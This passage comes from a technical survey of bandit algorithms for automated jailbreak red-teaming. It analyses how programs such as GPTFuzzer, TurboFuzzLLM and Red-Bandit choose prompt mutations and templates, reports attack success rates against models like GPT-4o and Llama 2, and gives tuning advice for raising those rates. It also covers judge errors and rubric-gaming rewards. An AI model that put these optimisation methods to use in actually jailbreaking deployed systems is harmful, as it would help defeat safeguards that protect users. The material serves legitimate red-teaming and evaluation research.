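The simplest rule credits the last mutation, which is the arm the program chose in that round. This can reward a mutation for success that came from the seed. Suppose role-framed prompts succeed 30% of the time and others 2%, and shortening has no effect on either. If half the seeds that the program shortens are role-framed, shortening appears to succeed 16% of the time. That rate rises as more role-framed prompts join the pool. LinUCB can correct for much of this if the context includes whether the seed is already role-framed, or the seed's past success rate, because it then learns how well shortening works on each kind of seed.

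*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that credits both the template it chose to mutate and that template's ancestors. The program learns which template to mutate, not which mutation to use. It starts with 77 human-written templates and keeps every mutated template that succeeds on at least one request, storing it in a tree under the template it came from. To choose a template, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score, which is an average reward plus an exploration bonus much like UCB1's. It may stop before the end of a branch, so that older templates stay in use. After the test, it updates the average reward of every template on the path it took.

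Without a correction, the program could keep mutating descendants of one early success. Yu and colleagues therefore replace a positive reward r with

$$\max(r - \lambda L,\; m)$$

where L is the length of the path, λ is a penalty per step and m is a minimum reward. Take λ = 0.1, m = 0.2 and a path of length 4. A template that works on half the requests has its reward cut from 0.5 to 0.1 and then raised to 0.2. A template that works on 1% of the requests also gets 0.2, so on long paths this rule can hide the difference between a strong template and a weak one.

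In the main comparison, the program tried each new template on all 100 requests and used the share of successes as the reward, r. A budget of 50,000 queries therefore produced only about 500 rewards, each an average of 100 verdicts. The target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023.

| How the program picked seeds | Requests broken by the best template | Requests broken by at least one of the best five |
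|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Each seed in turn | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Tree search with the length penalty | 60% | 87% |

Both learning rules clearly beat random choice. The advantage of tree search over UCB is less certain, because Yu and colleagues give only one result per rule, and a rate measured on 100 requests has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The range of mutations also mattered. With tree search but only one of the five mutations, the best template succeeded on 23% to 47% of the requests, depending on the mutation.

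**TurboFuzzLLM.** *TurboFuzzLLM* gives credit to the last mutation and, in a separate table, to the seed it was applied to. Earlier mutations in the chain get nothing. After each new template, the program updates the value Q of the mutation for the original template at the start of the chain:

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q + \eta\,(r + \gamma \max Q)$$

Here r is the new template's success rate, η = 0.4 is the learning rate, and max Q is the highest value of any mutation for the same original template, weighted by γ = 0.1. With this learning rate, a result from five updates ago has only 8% of the weight of the newest one, whereas LinUCB weights all results equally. The table records only the original template, so it doesn't distinguish seeds that are already role-framed from seeds from the same template that aren't. The problem with shortening can arise here too.

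The program was tested on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 200 requests and a budget of 4,000 queries. In this test, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full program | 98% |
| Random choice of mutation | 75% |
| GPTFuzzer's tree search for choosing seeds | 72% |
| Both of these changes | 76% |
| No new mutations | 54% |
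| No early exit | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |

Learning which mutation to use raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 23 points over random choice. However, replacing both learning rules lowered ASR no more than replacing either one alone, so their separate contributions are unclear.

Early exit had a larger effect. The program abandons a template if it fails on every request in a random sample of a tenth of those remaining, capped at 20. A template that works on 5% of requests has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the rule discards some useful templates but saves many queries. The 31% may overstate the value of early exit, because the program first tries the original templates without mutations, and without early exit this warm-up can use up much of the budget. With neither early exit nor a warm-up, ASR was 42%.

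The program also drops each request once an attempt at it succeeds. The remaining requests tend to be harder, so the same mutation earns smaller rewards later in the run. This violates LinUCB's assumption that the weights are fixed, even if the target never changes.

### When the judge is wrong

Let p be a mutation's true success rate, s the share of true successes that the judge detects, and f its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it reports as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the program will observe on average:

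$$\text{observed rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

If s and f are the same for every mutation and s is larger than f, the observed rate rises with p, so the ranking of the mutations stays correct. But the gaps between them shrink. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17, so the program needs more attempts to find the best mutation.

Unequal errors can reverse the ranking of two mutations. Suppose s = 0.9 for both. The first has p = 0.10 and f = 0.02, so its observed rate is 0.108. The second has p = 0.05 and f = 0.10, so its observed rate is 0.14. The program will come to choose the second more often, although it is half as effective. In 1,000 attempts, the second produces about 140 reported successes, of which 45 are real, while the first would produce about 108, of which 90 are real.

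More exploration does not correct the judge's errors, because it only makes the estimates of 0.108 and 0.14 more precise. The bonus measures uncertainty about the judge's average verdict, so it shrinks to zero even if that verdict is wrong.

False-positive rates probably vary between mutations because mutations fail in different ways. Refusals are easy to recognize, while irrelevant or useless answers are harder. On a set of 330 responses without any refusals, Mu found that only 64.7% of the successes JailbreakBench's judge reported were real. Mu's figures for this judge imply a false-positive rate of about 12%, compared with 3.9% for JADES. Suppose a judge never accepts a refusal but wrongly accepts 12% of failed answers that aren't refusals. A mutation's false-positive rate is then about 1% if nine in ten of its failures are refusals, and about 12% if almost none are.

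A judge's error rates also vary between targets. GPTFuzzer's judge, a small classifier, had s = 0.94 and f = 0.027 on responses from ChatGPT. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the human-written templates succeeded in about 1.2% of attempts. A judge with f = 0.027 would have marked at least 2.7% of attempts as successes, even if every attempt had failed. If the same judge scored these responses, its false-positive rate on Llama 2 must have been less than half its rate on ChatGPT.

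*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with human labels and finds that their accuracy depends on the attack and the target. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the ASR was multiplied by the share of reported successes that were real. This attack tries many random variations of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with f = 0.01 has a 39.5% chance of wrongly reporting at least one success in 50 failed attempts. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were often barely better than chance, but people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies only to these difficult cases.

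A tester who knows s and f for each mutation can correct the reward by replacing r with (r − f)/(s − f). In the example above, this brings the averages back to 0.10 and 0.05. But if f is about 0.10, the tester needs about 225 human-labelled failures per mutation to estimate it with a standard error of 2 percentage points, or nearly 16,000 for 70 mutations. Estimating one rate per family of mutations would take fewer labels but miss differences within the family.

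### Using several judges

A panel of judges can reduce errors if its members make different mistakes. *ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses three judge models and a fourth that decides when they disagree. If all four had s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and erred independently, the panel would have s = 0.972 and f = 0.028.

AdversaBench tests for errors in ordinary tasks rather than harmful output. It has 45 seed prompts in three categories: reasoning, following instructions and using tools. The program chooses among five mutations by epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.2 and records their success separately for each category, so the category serves as the context. Each seed gets up to five attempts. Khandelwal chose Llama 3.1 8B as the target because it was weak, and it failed on all 45 seeds. Instruction-following seeds took 2.4 attempts on average, and the others took 1.1.

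At that rate, the whole run had only about 70 attempts across 15 combinations of category and mutation, which is too few to learn much. Khandelwal reports that adding a misleading detail to the prompt earned an average reward of 1.00 on reasoning and tool use but 0.33 on instruction following. That difference would be a good reason to use context, but several of the paper's percentages fit an earlier pilot with 30 seeds better than the full set of 45. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with random choice.

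The panel's high agreement is not evidence of accuracy either. Two of the judges agreed on 87% of responses, but both reported a failure at least 90% of the time, and two judges voting at random at those rates would agree about as often. The judging was also not independent of the attack, because one of the three judges wrote the mutations for the first attempt and the model that settled disagreements wrote them from the second attempt on.

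*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives direct evidence that judges share mistakes. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong. A panel of such judges removes far fewer errors than a panel of independent judges would.

### Long runs of zeros

On a well-defended target, a program may go hundreds of attempts without a success. Until the first success, every prediction stays at zero and only the bonus guides the choice, so LinUCB chooses almost evenly from the pool. Changing α doesn't affect the choice at this stage, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

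Suppose only one of 70 mutations works, and it succeeds 10% of the time. A program that spreads its attempts evenly needs about 700 attempts on average to get its first success, or about ten per mutation. With a constant as the only feature and α = 2.63, the successful mutation then scores 0.88 and the others 0.79. If its next three attempts fail, its score falls below theirs and the program goes back to the others. With α = 0.5, that would take 12 failures. A large α is therefore especially harmful when successes are rare, because the program hardly follows up the few it gets.

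A program can get fewer zero rewards by testing each mutated template on many requests before it updates, as GPTFuzzer does. If a template works on 1% of requests, testing it on 100 gives a 63% chance of at least one success, but each reward then takes 100 queries.

Better seeds can also help. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on 46 requests for which no human-written template had jailbroken Llama-2-7B-Chat. It needed an average of 178 queries per request when it started from all 77 templates, and 22 when it started from the five that had worked best on this target. Finding those five had taken 7,700 queries, so starting from them saves queries overall only if the tester already has the results or plans many more tests on the same target.

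### What graded scores add and risk

Graded scores can guide the program before its first full success. Suppose two mutations have each failed 20 times, one with refusals and the other with partial answers that score 0.25 on average. LinUCB predicts 0 for both if rewards are binary. If rewards are graded and the only feature is a constant, it predicts 0 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so it will try the second more often. *D-Judge* (2026) includes a four-level graded scale from earlier work: refusal, vacuous answer, partial success and full success.

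Rewarding partial answers helps only if they are a sign that full ones are within reach. If the target has learned to give general information and withhold the harmful details, the program will keep collecting partial rewards without ever succeeding. Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a tool call or a cooperative reply may advance an attack without achieving its objective, and in a banking test it counts only a completed transaction as success.

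The scores may also be too inaccurate to use. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds no consistent relation between individual judges' scores and human ratings, and averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a more systematic error. Human red-teamers rephrased harmful questions in milder terms and got answers that scored highly and contained the grading rubric's keywords, but had too little detail to be useful. A bandit with the same rubric as its reward would learn to choose rewording for its high scores, even when the answers were not useful.

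One precaution is to learn from graded scores but count successes with a strict binary test, preferably using a different judge. *REPRO*, by contrast, uses one judge for both the search and the final score.

A reward that is easy to compute can be far from a human's ratings, as a student project at Stanford shows. The project tested how a model responds in conversations about mental health, with a bandit choosing the type of follow-up question. The reward came from a heuristic judge that looked for certain patterns in the text and rated severity from 0 to 3. The student also rated 40 responses by hand. The heuristic gave the same rating as the student for 20% of them and a higher one for the other 80%.

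A language model then rated 52 responses that the heuristic had flagged as at least mildly concerning, and it agreed on only five. On the 28 responses that also had human ratings, the model matched the human 75% of the time, while the heuristic matched the human 29% of the time. The judge was the same model as the target, so it was not independent, and it missed some problems that the human had found.

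The heuristic flagged a concern in 60% of the bandit's conversations and in 60% of those from beam search, which develops several conversations in parallel and keeps the most promising. The model judge confirmed 3 of the bandit's 16 flagged responses and 1 of beam search's 17. These numbers are too small to show which method was better, but the bandit had been rewarded for 13 responses that the model judge rated harmless.

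## LinUCB compared with simpler selection rules

Even with reliable rewards, LinUCB may not beat a simpler rule. Its features help only if different requests call for different mutations and the program can learn those differences within its budget.

### The most that context can add

Let $\mu_a(x)$ be the success rate of mutation a on requests with context x. A program that knew all these rates would pick the best mutation for each context. Without context, it could do no better than use the mutation with the highest average rate. The difference is the value of context:

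$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mu_a(x)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mu_a(x)\big]$$

In the earlier example of fraud and medical requests, choosing by topic raised success from 25% to 40%, so V is 15 percentage points. V can be zero even when the type of request affects success. For example, if mutation A succeeds on 60% of one type and 50% of the other, and mutation B succeeds on 20% and 30% respectively, A is the better choice for both types, so V is zero.

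V can't exceed the failure rate of the best single mutation. If one mutation succeeds on 95% of requests, even perfect features can add at most 5 percentage points to the success rate.

A tester with results for every mutation on every request can estimate V before running a bandit. Putting the measured rates into the formula overestimates V, because the highest measured rates are partly due to luck. Suppose 70 mutations all have a true success rate of 30%, and the tester has 14 requests in each of five categories. V is zero, but on average the best measured rate will be about 59% within a category and about 43% across all requests, so the formula gives 16 percentage points. To avoid this error, the tester can use half the requests to pick the best mutations and the other half to measure their success rates.

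V is also the gain for a program that is given every rate in advance. LinUCB has to estimate the rates, and the loss from the attempts it uses to do so can exceed V.

### Three gains that one comparison can mix

If LinUCB beats random choice, the improvement may come from learning which mutations work, from using the features, or from the exploration bonus. A comparison with random choice alone, such as the one for *Adaptive Instruction Composition*, can't show which of these is responsible.

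A tester can separate them by running the same program several times and changing one setting at a time.

| Run | Features | α | What the change from the previous run measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | none | |
| Greedy without context | constant only | 0 | learning |
| Greedy with context | constant and request features | 0 | context |
| LinUCB | constant and request features | above 0 | bonus |

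The greedy runs (α = 0) need a short warm-up that tries every mutation a few times. Without it, the program would stay with the first mutation that succeeded, because untried mutations have a prediction of zero. Another run with the constant and a bonus would show whether the bonus matters more when the program also has to learn about features.

No study discussed here makes all these comparisons. Each provides some of them, often with more than one thing changed at once.

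### Learning compared with random choice

Shukla and colleagues compared LinUCB with five other learning rules on their pool of 70 techniques. They trained each rule on the 9,036 training requests and tested it on 1,239 new ones that they had checked by hand. In the *transfer* setting, learning stopped before the test, and in the *continual* setting, it continued during the test. The 15 targets were open-weight models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters.

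The table gives average ASRs from the transfer test on held-out subject domains. Every program made one attempt per test request, so ASR per attempt equals ASR per request.

| Rule | Uses context | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized weighted majority (RWM) | no | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | no | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | no | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | yes | 47.2% |

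RWM is impractical because it learns from the results of all 70 techniques on every request, so it serves only as a reference point. EXP3 gives each technique a weight that grows with its successes. It picks techniques in proportion to their weights, but makes some picks at random regardless of weight. Like LinUCB, SquareCB and LinearCB predict success with a linear model, but they choose techniques at random, favoring the one with the highest prediction.

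In the main transfer test, Thompson sampling achieved the 37% gain over random choice mentioned earlier, and EXP3 gained about 27%. If these gains are in percentage points, both are consistent with a success rate of about 47% for random choice. Unmodified requests succeeded 44% of the time, so picking techniques at random was hardly better than using none. Some techniques in the pool make a request less likely to succeed, and the worst had an average success rate of only 5%.

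Much of the gain from learning comes from avoiding weak techniques. A tester who already knew which technique did best on average across the targets could have used it everywhere and reached 73%. Thompson sampling added about 12 points because it could settle on a different technique for each target.

Learning also helped when only weak techniques were available. Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 techniques with the highest averages and let the programs choose among the remaining ten. LinUCB, EXP3 and RWM still reached about 50%, compared with about 20% for random choice, probably because some techniques that fail on most targets work well on a few.

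ASR rose with the number of requests available for learning. When the programs could learn only from the 1,239 test requests, about 18 attempts per technique, the rules that receive only one result per request did much worse. RWM did about as well as before, which suggests that the other rules did worse because they had too few results to learn from, not because they lacked good techniques.

*Red-Bandit* offers a cleaner comparison because it changes only how the program chooses among ten attack styles, which include slang, role-play and historical scenarios. It tests uniform choice and epsilon-greedy against Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request. It makes this comparison once with an ordinary model writing the prompts and once with a separately trained version of the model for each style.

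| Model that writes the prompts | Uniform choice | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained for each style | 55.8% | 58.7% |

With trained models, learning which style to use added 2.9 percentage points to the success rate. The test set had 104 requests, so the gain was three successes and could easily be chance. Training may have improved the weaker styles enough that the choice of style mattered less. A tester who improves every mutation in a pool may therefore have less need for a bandit.

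### Context compared with no context

The results from Shukla and colleagues also limit how much context could have added. RWM uses the same probabilities for every request, so on average it can't beat the best single technique for each target. That technique must therefore succeed on roughly 86% of requests or more, so context could have added at most about 14 percentage points.

A program that could recognize the right technique for each request might gain a good part of those 14 points. When the programs tried five different techniques on each request, at least one succeeded on up to 97% of requests, averaged over the targets. Some of these successes will be judging errors, but another technique in the pool appears to work on most requests where the best technique fails.

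LinUCB scored about 15 points below Thompson sampling and slightly below EXP3, neither of which uses any information about the request. The other two contextual rules also scored below both.

A shortage of data per weight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shukla and colleagues compressed each embedding to ten numbers by a random projection, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix of random values. If attempts were spread evenly, each technique would get about 129, or about 13 per weight. Under the assumptions used in the earlier table of context sizes, predictions would then reflect 93% of a true difference between two techniques.

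The ten numbers produced by randomly projecting a prompt's embedding may carry little useful information. Such a projection typically changes the squared distance between two embeddings by about 45%, so prompts with different meanings can end up close together. A short request inside a long template can also have little effect on the embedding.

Shukla and colleagues chose LinUCB's ten features by testing several embedding models, three compression methods and sizes of 10, 20 and 32, then keeping the combination with the highest ASR on a separate set of 1,004 requests. Ten was the smallest size tested, so even fewer features might have worked better. All three contextual rules received this tuning, which makes it more striking that rules without it outperformed them.

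LinUCB may have explored too much, because α was left at its theoretical value of 2.63 instead of being tuned. With this value, the amount of exploration also depends heavily on the features. Suppose one technique succeeds 86% of the time and the other 69 succeed 47% of the time, whatever the request. With a constant as its only feature, LinUCB would give the best technique about 6,500 of the 9,036 attempts. If the features instead divided the requests into ten equally common groups, LinUCB would have to explore all 70 techniques in each group, and the best technique would get only about 700 attempts, even though it is the best in every group.

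Real embeddings fall somewhere between these cases, but the example shows that uninformative features can lower the success rate. A smaller α would reduce this drop.

SquareCB's low score probably has a similar cause. Even if its predictions were perfect, with the settings that Shukla and colleagues report it would pick the best technique in this simplified pool only about a quarter of the time. Its success rate would be 57%, close to the 54% in the table. EXP3 also explores during the test. The standard formula for its settings makes 14% of its picks random, which would lower its success rate here by about 5 points.

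The rules in the table thus differ both in how much they explore and in whether they use context. Shukla and colleagues say they don't know why the contextual rules did worse, but suggest that the context vectors may interact with the model that makes the predictions. Their results are good evidence against using LinUCB with these settings, but they don't show that features of the request are useless for choosing a jailbreak. Running LinUCB on the same pool with a constant as its only feature would help settle whether those features are useful.

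Context helped in *No One Size Fits All*, the later version of Cho and colleagues' study of question rewriting, which reports better results for LinUCB than the earlier version. The program again chooses among five rewrites using 17 yes-or-no features, and GPT-4o answers the questions. The researchers used 16 scenarios from 13 question-answering benchmarks, with about 1,050 questions in each.

| Rule | Uses context | Average accuracy |
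|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | yes | 76.6% |
| LinUCB | yes | 76.3% |
| EXP3 | no | 75.6% |
| Thompson sampling | no | 72.2% |
| No rewrite | | 68.1% |

As in the earlier version, how much context appears to help depends on which methods are compared. Context features improved Thompson sampling by 4.4 points, but LinUCB beat EXP3 by only 0.7 points on average, though it was ahead in 13 of the 16 scenarios.

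The comparison between learning rules and fixed rewrites is harder to trust. With the best fixed rewrite for each scenario, average accuracy is 68.9%. EXP3 doesn't use the question to choose a rewrite, so it should not do much better than that if all the figures were measured in the same way. Yet it scored almost 7 points higher, which the paper does not explain. The paper's regret figures are also inconsistent. Paraphrasing has a lower average regret per question than contextual Thompson sampling in one table, but a much higher total regret in another. The comparisons among the learning rules are probably more reliable, since all of them went through the same procedure.

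The contextual rules also used a wider range of rewrites. Their most common rewrite typically made up 25–30% of choices in a scenario, compared with 40–60% for the context-free rules. A rule that explores more will also spread its choices, so variety alone doesn't show that the features were useful. The small advantage over EXP3 suggests that much of the extra variety made little difference to accuracy.

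The researchers selected questions in a way that favors rewriting. They kept questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong in one to three of five reworded versions, and gave the bandit a reworded version. When they used the original wording and allowed the option of leaving a question unchanged, the contextual rules mostly settled on that option.

The two studies had almost the same amount of data per weight. In the rewriting study, 1,050 questions spread evenly over five rewrites and 17 features give about 12 attempts per weight, compared with 13 for Shukla and colleagues. LinUCB can therefore compete with context-free rules at this ratio. The researchers in the rewriting study chose features they had reason to think would matter and tuned the amount of exploration on separate data. A red-teamer could do both when choosing jailbreak mutations.

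Exploration does more harm in jailbreak selection than in question rewriting. The five fixed rewrites had average accuracies between 62% and 68%, so a program loses little when it tries the wrong one. In the jailbreak pool, average success rates ranged from 5% to 73%, and a random pick scored about 39 points lower than the best technique for the target. An α that is harmless for rewriting questions could be far too large for choosing jailbreaks from such a pool.

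The rewards also differ. In the rewriting study, the reward combined a model's verdict with two measures of similarity to the benchmark's correct answer, so near misses earned some credit. A red-teamer usually has no reference answer, and the previous section showed how partial credit can mislead the program. Success was also common in the rewriting study, whereas LinUCB may get rewards of zero almost every time against a well-defended target.

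The features describe what might make a question hard to understand, such as an ambiguous word or a nested clause. But a target can understand a harmful request and still refuse it. Features for jailbreaks would have to predict which mutation gets past the refusal, and features that work for misunderstandings may not.

### The bonus compared with greedy choice

*No One Size Fits All* also includes a rule that predicts with ridge regression, like LinUCB, but explores with epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1). It averaged 74.0%, compared with LinUCB's 76.3%. The rule's formula uses the question's features, so it differs from LinUCB mainly in how it explores, although one table lists it as context-free.

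Some of LinUCB's 2.3-point lead comes from epsilon-greedy making a tenth of its picks at random throughout the run. The lead therefore doesn't isolate the bonus's gain over greedy choice. A purely greedy version might have come closer to LinUCB, particularly since varied questions can produce some exploration. If one rewrite has the highest prediction for short questions and another for long ones, the program gathers data on both without any bonus.

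The bonus has no use once the program stops learning. But in Shukla and colleagues' pseudocode for the transfer setting, LinUCB keeps adding it to the predictions during the test. LinUCB can then choose a technique with few attempts because its estimate is uncertain, even though the program learns nothing from the result. A tester who wants the highest success rate should set α to zero for the test. In the continual setting, where LinUCB learns from these attempts, its ASR was 6% higher than in the transfer setting.

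#### More attempts on the same request

*Red-Bandit* shows that the choice between epsilon-greedy and UCB can depend on the number of attempts per request. Both rules choose among the ten trained styles. Epsilon-greedy uses ε = 0.1, and UCB uses the standard UCB1 bonus. The table gives Success@1 and Success@10.

| Target | Epsilon-greedy, Success@1 | UCB, Success@1 | Epsilon-greedy, Success@10 | UCB, Success@10 |
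|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4% | 33.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 30.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 24.0% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 29.8% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

With one attempt per request, epsilon-greedy did better than UCB on five of the six targets. A run at that setting has only 104 attempts, about ten per style, and UCB uses most of them to explore. With ten attempts per request, UCB did better on three targets, worse on one and equally well on two.

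Spreading attempts across styles can raise Success@10 even when it lowers the success rate per attempt, and the results for GPT-4o suggest why. If attempts succeeded independently at epsilon-greedy's one-attempt rate of 36.6%, ten attempts would succeed on 99% of requests, but the actual figure was 85.6%. For UCB, the same calculation gives 97%, and the actual figure was 93.3%. The style that works best overall rarely works on some requests, so repeating it on them achieves little. UCB spreads its attempts more widely, so it has a better chance of reaching a style that works.

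The evidence for this advantage is limited. The figures in the table come from a keyword judge, which can count irrelevant answers as successes. A second test used the HarmBench benchmark, with a trained classifier as the judge and six open-weight targets. Epsilon-greedy did better than UCB on five of the six targets with ten attempts per request, and on four with twenty. On Llama 2 7B, epsilon-greedy led with ten attempts, at 69.0% against 65.5%, but UCB led with twenty, at 85.0% against 83.5%.

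These runs show that a tester should choose the amount of exploration to suit the measure they care about. A program that gets one attempt per request needs to settle on a good mutation quickly, while one that gets ten can try several. The runs can't show how LinUCB's bonus would perform, because it also depends on the features.

#### The program's choices as a diagnosis

*Red-Bandit* also proposes using the distribution of choices to diagnose a target's weaknesses. If the program keeps choosing role-play, for instance, the developer should look at how the target handles role-play. The table shows the style each rule chose most often in the runs with ten attempts per request, and that style's share of the attempts.

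| Target | Epsilon-greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypotheticals, 75.7% | Hypotheticals, 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Uncommon dialects, 71.3% | Historical scenarios, 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Uncommon dialects, 45.6% | Historical scenarios, 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | Slang, 45.8% | Historical scenarios, 23.7% |

Epsilon-greedy and UCB agree on only one of the four targets. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy chose slang far more often than any other style, but slang was among the styles UCB chose least. A developer would therefore work on a different problem depending on which run they relied on.

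Epsilon-greedy can settle on a style because of a few early successes and then collect too little data on the others to correct the mistake. UCB avoids this by trying the other styles more often, but this makes the styles' shares of attempts more similar. On GPT-4o, the nine styles other than historical scenarios each had between 7% and 10% of attempts. These shares are too close to rank the styles.

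A style's share of the attempts also depends on ε or the size of the bonus, which are set in the program and are not properties of the target. A more useful diagnosis would give the number of attempts and successes for each style. For a style with 20 attempts and a true success rate of 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Before deciding what to fix, a developer could send each of the leading styles an equal number of new requests and compare the results.

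## Is jailbreak success linear in the features?

LinUCB may have scored poorly in the jailbreak comparison because its features carried little information or because it explored too much. Its central assumption, that success is linear in the context, may also be false.

### What the premise requires

LinUCB assumes that, for each mutation, some weighted sum of the features equals the exact success rate in every context that can occur. This assumption concerns the average, so it can hold even though the result of a single attempt, 0 or 1, almost never equals the prediction. If 30% of attempts in a context succeed, the correct prediction is 0.3, and the differences between individual results and 0.3 are noise.

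The premise can also hold when the context leaves out a relevant feature. For example, if success depends on the tone of the request and the context ignores tone, the success rate in each context is an average over tones. That average can still be linear in the features, as long as the mix of tones in each context stays the same during the run.

Whether jailbreak success is linear in the features depends on the target and on which features the tester chooses. If the context records only which of five categories a request belongs to, and each mutation has its own weights, success is always linear because each weight can equal the mutation's success rate in that category. Linearity can fail when a feature takes many values or when several features apply at once. For example, if a mutation works on requests of up to 100 words and fails on longer ones, no linear function of word count can reproduce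 the drop. Linearity also fails if the success rate rises with complexity and then levels off, or if one feature's effect depends on the value of another, since a linear model adds up each feature's effect separately.

That last problem, an *interaction*, seems likely for jailbreaks, because the target must both comply and give a useful answer. Suppose one feature raises the chance of compliance from 50% to 90%, and another raises the chance that a compliant answer is useful from 40% to 80%. The success rates are then 20% with neither feature, 36% with the first, 40% with the second and 72% with both. Adding the separate effects gives 56% for both. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is off by 4 percentage points on each. An interaction of this kind would do little harm unless two mutations had nearly equal success rates.

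Scaling can also introduce an error. The contexts that Shukla and colleagues used for LinUCB have ten numbers, scaled to length 1, and no constant. If a mutation succeeds on exactly 80% of every kind of request, its success rate is then not linear in the features unless its contexts all lie in one hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. The error is small if all the prompts from a mutation have similar embeddings. Adding a constant after the scaling removes the error but requires one more weight per mutation.

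### Predictions below 0 and above 1

LinUCB can predict a success rate below 0 or above 1 because a linear function isn't confined to that range. Such a prediction doesn't by itself disprove that success is linear in the features. Noisy weight estimates can produce one, especially early in a run, even when the true weights give a possible rate in every context.

An impossible prediction, such as a 120% success rate, matters only if it changes which mutation scores highest. Suppose a mutation succeeds on 10% of basic requests and 60% of both intermediate and advanced ones, and the context codes these levels as 0, 1 and 2. If the program has tried it only on the first two levels, a line through those results predicts 110% for advanced requests. LinUCB then prefers it to a mutation that succeeds on 80% of them. Limiting predictions to between 0% and 100%, as LinearCB does, wouldn't help, because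 100% is still higher than 80%.

The program corrects this mistake when it tries the mutation on advanced requests, where only 60% of attempts succeed, and lowers its prediction. But it may never correct a prediction that is too low. If the success rates were instead 60%, 10% and 50%, the line through the first two levels would predict −40% for advanced requests, so LinUCB would rank the mutation below one that succeeds on 20% of them. Only the exploration bonus could then make the program try the better mutation, and that bonus shrinks as data from the other levels accumulate.

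### A missing interaction

In the next example, LinUCB can't learn the best policy however long it runs, even though every prediction looks reasonable. Requests have two yes-or-no features, and all four combinations are equally common. Mutation M succeeds half the time when exactly one feature is present and never otherwise. Mutation N succeeds 30% of the time on every request.

| Features present | True rate of M | Linear prediction for M | Rate of N | Better choice |
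|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 25% | 30% | N |
| First only | 50% | 25% | 30% | M |
| Second only | 50% | 25% | 30% | M |
| Both | 0% | 25% | 30% | N |

If the program has tried M equally often on all four kinds of request, the best linear fit is 25% everywhere. Among requests with the first feature, M succeeds on 50% of one half and none of the other, which averages 25%. The average is the same without that feature, so its weight is zero, and so is the second feature's weight. More data would only make the estimate of 25% more precise. Once the bonuses are small, the program always picks N and succeeds 30% of the time. Choosing the better mutation for each request would succeed 40% of the time, so the program loses about 100 successes per 1,000 attempts.

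In practice LinUCB decides where to try M, so its data may be unbalanced and the fit may differ, but no linear fit can produce the right choices. A linear fit's predictions for "first only" and "second only" always add up to the same total as those for "neither" and "both". To choose correctly, LinUCB would need both predictions in the first pair to be above 30% and both in the second to be below 30%, which is impossible if the totals are equal. The best it can do is use M on one of the two kinds of request where M works, for an overall success rate of 35%.

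Adding the product of the two features solves the problem. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal to 1 when the features are present, the formula

$$0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 - z_1 z_2$$

gives M's true rate in all four cases. The model is still linear in its weights, so LinUCB needs no other change.

Choosing which products to include is difficult. A context with 17 yes-or-no features has 136 pairs, so with a constant, the features themselves and every pair, each mutation would need 154 weights. That is more than the roughly 129 attempts per mutation in the jailbreak study's training run. With that many attempts, a tester can include only a few products and has to choose them using earlier results or knowledge of the target.

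### What a persistent error costs

Let ε be the largest gap between the true success rate and the best linear approximation to it. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that an algorithm that gradually eliminates arms has regret over n rounds with k arms of at most the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,n \ln(nk)} + \varepsilon\, n \sqrt{d}\, \ln n$$

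The first term is the loss incurred while learning, and it shrinks relative to n as the run gets longer. The second is the loss from using the wrong model. It grows at least in proportion to n, so the loss per attempt never approaches zero.

The factor √d arises because the prediction for one arm combines results from other arms, and their errors can add up. If ε is 5 percentage points and there are 36 features, ε√d is 30 points per attempt, before constants and the logarithm. This is a worst case, but it means LinUCB isn't guaranteed to make near-optimal choices even when the linear model is close to correct for every arm.

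*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows that one unusual arm can be enough to cause this kind of loss. The result applies to algorithms whose regret is of order d√T whenever the linear model is correct. To keep its regret that low on a linear problem with about √T arms, such an algorithm can try the inferior arms only about d√T times in total, or about d times each on average. At least one arm therefore gets no more than about d tries, however long the run. If that arm's reward were instead high enough to make it the best, the algorithm would have a substantial chance of failing to detect this in so few tries, and it would then lose a fixed amount in almost every round.

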